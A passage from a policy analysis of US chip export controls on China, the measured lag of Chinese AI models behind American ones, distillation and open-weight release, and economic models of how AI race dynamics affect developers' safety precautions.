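its earlier level without any extra research. Liu and colleagues' result avoids this problem because they measured spending itself, but the 2007 rule was far narrower than today's controls. A company can also file many patents and still lack the machine it needs to make the chip.

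The studies suggest that a company under controls tries harder and sells less. Something similar happened to Huawei's phone business, which lost its supply of advanced processors after 2020 and did not return to the market with its own until August 2023. Huawei says it has since sold more than 100 million devices with its own processors. YMTC suffered badly when the US put it on the Entity List in 2022, but it had 13% of the world market for flash memory by early 2026, helped by high memory prices.

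### What happened to American and allied companies

The acceleration argument also holds that controls weaken China's competitors by taking away revenue they would have spent on research. Andreas Schumacher tested this in CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* The study compares thirty leading chip companies, all from the United States and allied countries, so it can't show whether China's industry sped up.

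Schumacher sorted the companies by what their managers had told investors about the controls. Those affected by the October 2022 rules spent 68% more on research in the next two years than in the two years before, while unaffected companies spent 27% more. Both groups had raised spending by about 30% after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019.

The controls didn't cause the larger increase. The affected companies sold AI chips or the machines for making them, and demand for both was rising sharply. Schumacher's comparison shows that the boom more than made up for any loss in China, but a company in a weaker market might not be able to make up such a loss.

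Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found more damage, estimating that the controls had wiped $130 billion off affected American suppliers' market value and reduced their profitability and employment, according to CEPA's *US China tech controls face problematic diagnosis*. Albertson and colleagues report that the same research found American suppliers stopped selling even to Chinese companies that the controls did not target, while Chinese buyers found new suppliers in China and other countries. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models future losses of American revenue, research and jobs under hypothetical scenarios, up to a complete ban on sales to China.

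CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* says Washington "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American chipmaking tools. This is compatible with the slower growth in research spending, because a Chinese factory can replace an American machine with a Japanese one, which doesn't help Chinese toolmakers.

### The missing comparison, and what to look for by 2028

Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without controls after 2022. Without them, Nvidia would have taken more of the Chinese market, which would have hurt Huawei. But SMIC could have bought better machines, and foreign toolmakers would have taught its engineers to use them. Industry sources told CSIS that before October 2022 these toolmakers sometimes did research on advanced manufacturing for Chinese clients. Washington also imposed its first broad limits on chips and on equipment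 on the same day, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

China has grown quickly in industries that Washington left alone, so it evidently doesn't need to be cut off to build an industry fast. It came to dominate solar cells and the machines for making them, and its share of the world's production of older chips rose from about 17% in 2015 to 32% in 2023 and 40% in 2025. The comparison with advanced chips is rough, because solar cells are far easier to make, and the controls may have sped up the growth in older chips by leaving Chinese investors fewer other places to put their money.

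The 2015 roadmap is another benchmark because it predates the controls. In September 2024 Bernstein Research expected China to beat the targets for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. The roadmap also called for Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. If China meets that target, it will be hard to argue that the controls slowed its toolmakers much.

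Output in 2028 will be better evidence of the controls' effect than today's figures, because new factories and machines take years to build. The thresholds below are judgement calls.

| Measure | Latest evidence | Would favour "speed up" by 2028 | Would favour "slow down" by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished Ascend chips a year | Enough processors for 1.2 million to over 6 million in 2027 | More than 6 million, with Chinese memory | Fewer than 2 million |
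| CXMT's yield on HBM3E | 20% to 30% | About 70%, in mass production | Below 50%, or only small volumes |
| Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market | About 25% | More than half | About a third or less |
| Chinese lithography | Dry machines in factories | Immersion machines making 7-nanometre chips | No immersion machines in mass production |

The number of Ascends could be misleading on its own. If SMIC makes enough processors for 6 million chips on foreign machines that Chinese companies bought before the rules tightened, that would show that the equipment controls had failed, but not that the ban on Nvidia's chips had created a self-sufficient rival. A smaller number made on Chinese machines, with Chinese memory, would be stronger evidence for Huang's side, because Washington would have little left to withhold.

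## How far behind are Chinese models, and how do their developers manage with fewer chips?

In September 2026 President Trump said the United States led China in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put the lead at two years, CBS News reported. Two months earlier, some commentators had thought the lead was gone. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Organisations that run the same tests on many models mostly find a gap of four to eight months.

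### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no model had been clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This standard was lenient because the open-weight model only had to beat the older model in 5% of simulated reruns. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months.

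They compared open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. This made little difference because the leading open-weight models were Chinese, and Alibaba's best closed model scored about the same as Moonshot's open model.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks, from mathematics to hacking. Its statisticians treat models like students taking an exam. Each model has a capability and each task a difficulty, and

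chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

so a model solves half the tasks whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI then converts capability to a points scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the odds differ by a factor of

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with models that were only two months old.

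In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covered only hacking. It found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

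Later tests, summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, gave similar results:

| Who measured | When in 2026 | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May | Best open-weight model and best model overall | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five subjects | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
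| Epoch AI | September | Open and closed models on furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 and closed models on hacking | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI and UK AISI also tested Kimi K3 together in July, but did not estimate how many months it lagged. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 never took full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, but the results don't support the claim that China had caught up.

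### Why the answers differ

Developers can prepare for public tests, and Chinese developers may do so more than American ones. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one public mathematics contest, but on a private programming test DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of four months gives CAISI's estimate of eight, though that may be a coincidence. But private tests can exaggerate the gap if the company hosting an open-weight model runs it badly.

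CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing. *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the lead has stayed roughly constant on the index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. However, CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, so it could not choose the ones on which DeepSeek did worst.

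A lag in months is also different from a gap in scores. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Anthropic's newest model had already scored 60. Percentages can be even less informative. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at a record low of around 3%, but two models can both score near 100% on an easy test and be far apart on a hard one.

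Unreleased models could account for part of Trump's larger figure. If the public models are seven months apart, a one-year American lead would require American developers to have internal models five months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese developers to have none ahead of theirs. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 as too dangerous. Five months later, according to an American developer cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Trump named no measure, so nobody can check his estimate against the others.

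China is not a year behind in everyday use of AI. Global Times reported an official Chinese body's estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June. Many American companies use Chinese models because the models are cheap. At advertised prices, one run of UK AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

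### Getting more from each chip

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 calculations and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek reached a similar level of capability eight months later with about a seventh of the compute. Some of that reduction would have come with time anyway, because every developer learns from published research.

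Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out eleven days apart in the summer of 2025 and took almost the same compute to train. Alibaba's model scored 145.8 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's scored 140.8. The margins of error overlap, and Alibaba may have prepared its model more for public tests, so the result is only weak evidence that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently.

One way to save compute is to use only part of the model at a time. In a "mixture of experts", engineers divide much of the network into blocks, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for any one token. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter per token, so Epoch AI's estimate of 4.8 × 10^24 calculations implies that Alibaba trained the model on

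4.8 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 22 billion) ≈ 36 trillion tokens

Processing the same data with all 235 billion parameters active would have taken nearly eleven times as much computation. The true saving is smaller, because a model that uses all its parameters is generally better than a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size. The chips must still hold every parameter in memory.

Using numbers with fewer bits reduces that burden. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes as 16-bit numbers and 1.4 terabytes as 4-bit numbers. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so an operator would need about 40 of them just to store the 16-bit version and about 10 for the 4-bit one. DeepSeek trained its V3 model mostly with 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia's chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Rounding errors can build up during training, so engineers keep the most sensitive steps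 at higher precision and save somewhat less than half the computing time.

Long conversations need memory too. For every token, a model stores numbers that it consults when it writes the next one. Meta's Llama 3 405B stores 2,048 of them in each of its 126 layers. DeepSeek V3 compresses them to 576 in each of 61 layers. At two bytes a number, each token takes up

126 × 2,048 × 2 ≈ 516,000 bytes in Llama 3 405B
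61 × 576 × 2 ≈ 70,000 bytes in DeepSeek V3

A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 52 gigabytes of memory with Meta's model and 7 with DeepSeek's. Compression alone cuts the memory needed by a factor of about 3.6, and having about half as many layers accounts for the rest of the reduction. The same amount of memory can serve about seven times as many long conversations with DeepSeek's model, which is valuable to China because it struggles to make high-bandwidth memory.

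Switching to Huawei's chips doesn't reduce the compute developers need, but the US government can't withhold them. The open-source project vLLM Ascend, whose software runs models on these chips, lists support for DeepSeek V4 Pro on several Huawei systems, according to Global Times. Training models on the chips is harder than running them. Paul Triolo, now at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

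American developers can use the same methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, is also a mixture of experts. Efficiency helps China keep up, but a company with ten times as many chips can apply a published improvement to all of them.

### Distillation

A developer that distils a stronger model sends it many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the work of finding or writing good examples, and it can be cheap. CAISI lists GPT-5.4 mini at $4.50 per million output tokens, so a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $45,000. Even at ten times that price, the answers would cost far less than a large training run.

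Distillation mainly helps with post-training, in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. It does not replace pretraining, the long training run on huge amounts of text that gives a model its basic abilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution therefore expects American measures against distillation to slow updates to existing Chinese models first, and limits on rented compute to delay new flagship models.

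In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI linked part of another attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's design and denies that they came from distillation. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but that analysts think it is not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

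The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible cause of Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. American developers block many hacking requests from ordinary customers, so a model trained on their models' answers would learn little about writing exploits. Moonshot might equally have put less effort into hacking than into web design.

### Does scarcity favour open weights?

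A company with few chips has to divide them between training its next model and serving users. If it publishes a model, cloud companies and customers can run it on their own hardware, so the developer loses some revenue but can keep more of its chips for training. This could free many chips, because in the ChinaTalk estimate of Chinese demand, chips serving users outnumbered those used for training by more than three to one.

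Company behaviour fits this explanation only loosely. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish their flagship models, while Alibaba, which has more chips, has kept its largest Qwen models closed. But Alibaba may also keep them closed because it can sell access through its cloud business. Meta published Llama 3 405B when it had plenty of chips, so scarcity is not the only reason to publish.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Chinese interest in open models is linked to American policy. It counts how often developers copied, or "forked", software projects related to language models around major American policy announcements. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for those associated with China, but by only 0.012 for American ones. The gap was widest around export controls on compute. After the 2022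 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards subjects such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

The difference is striking, but the increase is only about one extra fork per Chinese project every seven weeks. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and other AI news may have coincided with later announcements. Forks also measure the use of open software, not a company's reasons for publishing its model. Jin and colleagues present their results as an association and note that both governments promoted open-source AI before the chip controls tightened.

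Commercial and political motives also help explain why Chinese developers publish their models. A start-up that does so can win foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese server. China's State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and the House committee sees a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese models.

Recent licences favour the commercial explanation for open release over chip scarcity. Some now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which suggests that developers first gave models away to attract users and now want to be paid. Scarcity could still play a part, because a cloud company that pays for a licence runs the model on its own chips. It probably makes open release more attractive to small developers that already had other reasons to choose it. A better test would be whether Moonshot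 keeps publishing its flagship models once it has enough chips to serve every customer willing to pay.

### Restricting Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published their report on Chinese models on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. The committees compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. Their recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, and punishing illicit distillation.

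A ban would be hard to enforce. Anyone can download a model, alter it and build it into another product under a new name, and the committees acknowledge that tracing such copies is much harder than finding a piece of equipment. A ban also wouldn't take copies away from attackers abroad. The committees cite reports that a hacker used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026.

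Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to think about the costs and benefits of releasing a powerful model. Withholding it only delays people who can't get something similar elsewhere. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. If each group's chance of success stays constant over time, the shares still without one after a year are

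e^(−1 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 39% of attackers
e^(−1 ÷ 1.43) ≈ 50% of defenders

Immediate release would therefore give new abilities to more defenders than sophisticated attackers. But nearly all amateur attackers would gain too, because they have almost no other source of these abilities, and nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. The baseline times are themselves assumptions, and Commey finds that, depending on the assumptions, the best policy can be controlled access, early access for defenders, or open release with or without safeguards.

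The model also shows why a few months' lag matters for security. Suppose defenders take four months on average to put a new American model to use, and a Chinese open-weight equivalent appears after six months. With Commey's figure for attackers, defenders have about a 65% chance of being ready before either attackers or the public get a comparable model. If the Chinese model appears after four months, the chance falls to about 56%.

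### What to expect in 2027

In most forecasts since the November rule on rented compute, the gap widens. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could reach nine months. According to VietnamPlus' *Khoảng cách công nghệ AI Mỹ-Trung Quốc có thể nới rộng*, Nick Patience of the research firm Futurum expects the gap to widen throughout 2027, until Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can supply enough chips. He thinks the largest training runs will be affected most and smaller models much less.

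There are early signs of delay. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Tencent's Martin Lau has said that training of the company's Hunyuan models will slow, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The large companies have other income and stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but small developers need new models to attract investors, so a long delay could put them out of business.

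The US government has not said what lead it wants. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. The thresholds here are therefore judgement calls. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is a sensible starting point because some of its tests are private. A lag of twelve months or more at the end of 2027, measured the same way, would count in favour of the controls. A lag of eight months or less would count against them, provided BIS had stopped most of the rentals.

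The gap could also widen for reasons other than the controls. American developers might speed up, in which case Chinese models would keep improving at their old pace. Better defences against distillation would probably slow the smaller updates between flagships. If the controls were responsible, the time between flagship releases should grow, especially at Moonshot and Alibaba, which Triolo says rely more heavily on chips abroad.

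## When does a lead make a developer more careful?

Supporters of chip denial hope that American developers would use a longer lead to be more careful, but nothing obliges them to. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of what competitors in an AI race would do. These models show which assumptions the argument about leads depends on, but they cannot forecast a real company's behaviour because they leave out most of what happens inside it.

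### A race between two teams

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and picks a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

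Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − *D*, so winning is worth just under *s* − *D* to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s* on average. The follower therefore undercuts the leader when

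*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > *D*/*e*

The leader can choose at most *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D* is larger than *e*. It will choose this maximum because it wins anyway and can lose the prize only through a disaster.

Suppose full precautions would take a developer 20 months and the leader is 6 months ahead, so *D* is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which takes 12 months. The follower could still finish first by stopping its precautions after 6 months. But its system would then have only a 30% chance of working, and it would do just as well by letting the leader win. A leader can therefore spend longer on precautions than the length of its lead, as long as its rival also fears a disaster.

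### Adding chip controls

The same formula shows how controls could help or backfire. The numbers in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Situation | Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*D*/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new controls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Controls lengthen the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Controls also raise enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
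| Self-reliance then halves the lead | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

With the longer lead, the leader is exactly as careful as before if enmity rises to

0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67

How careful the leader is depends only on the ratio of its lead to enmity. Controls that lengthen the lead by a third make the leader less careful if they raise enmity by more than a third.

The enmity in the formula is the follower's, because the formula uses it to determine whether the follower will take risks to win. Here it means how China's leaders and developers would feel about an American victory, regardless of how much Washington dislikes Beijing. Export controls fall on the follower, so they could easily raise its enmity. They may not always do so, since Xi greeted Trump warmly three days after the rule on remote access.

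The model has a single race with one finish, so the last row applies only if that race is still going when Chinese factories can supply enough good chips.

### Which rival is closest?

When there are more than two teams, *D* is the gap between the first and the second, and an American leader's closest rival is probably also American.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their model is easy to extend to teams with different enmities. The leader then has to keep each rival from undercutting it, so its safety level is limited by the smallest *D*/*e* among its rivals. Suppose an American rival is behind by 0.1 and has an enmity of 0.2, which allows a safety level of 0.5. The Chinese rival from the first row of the table allows 0.6. The leader stays at 0.5, even if controls raise the level the Chinese rival allows to 0.8. But if the controls also raise Chinese enmity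 above 0.8, that level falls below 0.5 and the leader becomes less careful.

The result changes if American developers trust one another more. With an enmity of 0.1, the American rival would no longer limit the leader, and a longer lead over China would make the leader more careful. A binding safety rule for all American developers could have a similar effect. In this version of the model, chip controls increase safety most when something else has already eased the race between American developers.

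### What the competitors know

Real developers do not know one another's capabilities exactly. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, or not even that. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

- 50% if no team knows any capability, including its own;
- 78% if each team knows only its own;
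- 67% if every team knows both.

Complete ignorance is the safest case, because a team that learns it is barely ahead will drop most of its precautions. But companies that publish test results can hardly remain completely ignorant, so the comparison between the other two cases matters more.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, compare public and private knowledge of capabilities among states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover they are far apart and compete less, while others discover they are close and cut safety drastically to win. On balance, the race is less dangerous when capabilities are public, except when it is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage makes victory much more likely.

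False beliefs about a rival can be dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues note from earlier research that a competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability. An American developer that believed the July 2026 claims that China had caught up would have thought its lead was close to zero, and under the formula it could then take almost no precautions. Careful tests by bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI could prevent such mistakes, but they would make matters worse if they showed that the race really was close and decisive.

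### A dangerous follower

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption suits a race to a single all-powerful system, but not a market in which a Chinese open-weight model appears some months after its American equivalent and anyone can misuse it. If the leader has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster and the follower, independently, has a 60% chance, the chance that both avoid one is 54%, and no amount of extra caution by the leader can raise it above 60%.

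A follower may also be more reckless because it is behind. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits, but could deploy a system it barely understands, with a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster. Otherwise the leader wins safely. With the payoffs above, the gamble is better than waiting if the follower's enmity exceeds

0.2 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4

When the follower is so far behind that its chance of winning is 5%, the gamble is worthwhile only if its enmity exceeds 0.8.

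*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses a fuller version in which two states learn about a technology over time and decide when to deploy it. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A lead is most dangerous when the states are highly hostile and the follower is close behind, because the follower then cuts corners to gain an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower draws level.

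Controls that leave China slightly behind and much more hostile could produce that situation. Controls that put victory out of China's reach might avoid it, and so might a race in which China was level with the US. The measured lag of a few months suggests that Chinese developers are capable followers. But the model is about states seeking a decisive strategic advantage, and a company that sells a chatbot has less reason to gamble.

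In the same model, making a risky technology somewhat safer can lead governments to deploy it when they would otherwise have held back. The added risk from deployment then offsets part of the benefit of safety research, or even outweighs it.

A leader might also offer a rival benefits for leaving the race. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as Belfield's plan offers China chips in exchange for inspections. When winning is very valuable, this kind of deal works only if the gap between leader and follower is the right size.

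### The safety tax

In the cases discussed so far, every precaution slows the developer down. The safety tax is the extra cost of deploying a system that does what people want, compared with an equally capable one that may not. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes this tax in a model where developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, which makes the model especially relevant to chip policy.

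In their model, performance grows with the compute spent on it, raised to the power *β*. Safety grows with the compute spent on safety, raised to the power *α*, but performance divides it by a factor that depends on the size of the tax, *θ*. If a developer doubles its spending on both, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

2^(*α* − *θβ*)

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the odds of safety start at 9 to 1, or 90%. With a heavy tax (*θ* = 1.5), doubling the compute lowers the odds to 7.6 to 1, or 88%. With a light tax (*θ* = 0.5), it raises them to 10.7 to 1, or 91%. When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes them safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, which is 1 in this example. A general chip shortage therefore improves safety if capabilities increase faster than safety as models grow. If the tax is light, the shortage mostly takes away compute that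 would have made the models safer.

Chip controls hurt one side much more than the other. Jensen and colleagues did not model that directly, but they did model a compute subsidy for a single developer. Unless the safety tax is light, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely, because the developer puts much of the extra compute into performance. A very large subsidy makes a disaster extremely unlikely, because rivals can hardly compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. If controls work in a similar way, a modest American advantage could be worse than none, while an overwhelming one would be much safer.

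This result has two limits. It assumes a fixed prize for winning, but frontier developers earn more from better models. A company that earns more from every improvement would keep pushing for performance even without a rival. Jensen and colleagues also tested their claims by computer at many chosen values instead of proving them.

They also found that helping a somewhat more safety-conscious developer often lowers overall safety, because its rival responds by taking less care. So even if American developers are a little more careful than Chinese ones, favouring them may not make the race safer.

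How heavy the tax is in practice remains uncertain. It can even be negative when customers insist on safety, as buyers of self-driving cars do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes the more common view that companies which delay a model for extra tests risk losing customers to less cautious competitors. But *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can also lead a company to hold back a product so that it can learn from its rivals' mistakes.

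Taking resources away from developers does not reliably make them safer either. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms with more resources always build human-level AI sooner, but whether the extra resources make a disaster more or less likely depends on the size of the market. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

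### A race in which developers can slow down

Real developers can change speed as they watch one another. *Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that each decide when to stop for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both are known to be rational, they stop in time to limit the danger. If they find out slowly, or neither trusts the other, they may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection is not always better, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

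Their second model lets firms pause and start again. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a steady rate, and both firms are in danger whenever the better of their systems is ahead of it. Suppose that racing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year, that its rival's racing lowers them by 10%, and that safety research moves half as fast as capabilities can. If being ahead of safety carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, the two limits that matter are

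(1 − 0.5) × (20% − 10%) = 5%
(1 − 0.5) × 20% = 10%

When the risk is below 5%, the firms cannot sustain joint restraint. Between 5% and 10%, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 10%, it no longer makes sense to race unconditionally. Fudenberg and Koh think this may apply to the United States and China as well as to companies. If so, a president who thinks the risk is small will race however long his country's lead is.

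The leader has a harder choice here than in Armstrong's model, because pausing lets the follower catch up. It may pause if safety research is only slightly behind its system, but if safety research is far behind, it races forever. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can build better models internally before anyone notices has more to gain by breaking an informal agreement to hold back. Requiring developers to report unreleased models could help.

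Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equally matched developers as they progress from AI that can do the engineering work of AI research to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 4% chance under a common limit on research. The main inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates.

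In the model, spending more on safety is also a poor substitute for going slower. If all three had to devote 25% of their compute to safety, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. But slowing down takes drastic cuts because compute doubles every six months. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research delays the finish by just four months. By Gan's formula, taking 69 months to finish would mean cutting that share from 50% to about 0.06%.

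On average, Gan attributes 65% of the extra danger from racing to the contest for first place, and the rest to each developer's disregard for the risk it imposes on the others. The contest's share falls to 44% if the assumed catastrophe risk is 25% instead of 75%. Both shares depend on the strength of the contest, which Gan set so that the racing developers would put half their compute into research. The model therefore cannot be used to measure how strong competition really is.

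The contest could end if one developer had an unbeatable lead or if none had a lead at all. If all three developers published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they slow to the coordinated pace. Chinese developers publish the parameters of finished AI models, which reveals much less than publishing all findings immediately would. By contrast, if only one developer slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way.

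These newer models are more informative about speed than about spending. Gan holds each developer's safety effort fixed, and Fudenberg and Koh let safety research advance at a rate the firms cannot influence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise assumes that all competitors learn about safety at the same rate, which they cannot influence. So none of these models can show whether a developer with a longer lead would hire more safety researchers.

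### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple AI race in pairs. The game resembles the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where safe developers pay an extra cost and advance more slowly. In each round, a player chose "safe" development, which moved them one step forward, or "unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

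The results did not support the predictions the researchers had announced in advance. Players were about as likely to choose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants and found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

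The evidence about leads is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just made an unsafe choice showed no such reduction when ahead. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so neither player had to consider a disaster that would ruin both.

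The researchers also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. At low risk, players who always chose unsafe development did best. At the highest risk, the most successful players started with safe development and then copied their opponent. But the simulation matched the participants best when success had very little influence on which strategies spread, so much of the participants' behaviour may have been noise.

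### What would have to be measured

Applying any of these models to the United States and China would require figures that are mostly missing.

| What the models need | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the nearest rival | Public tests that put China four to eight months behind | The gaps between American developers, including their unreleased models |
| Time that full precautions would take | Delays that developers announce | Dates and compute for each round of tests and repairs |
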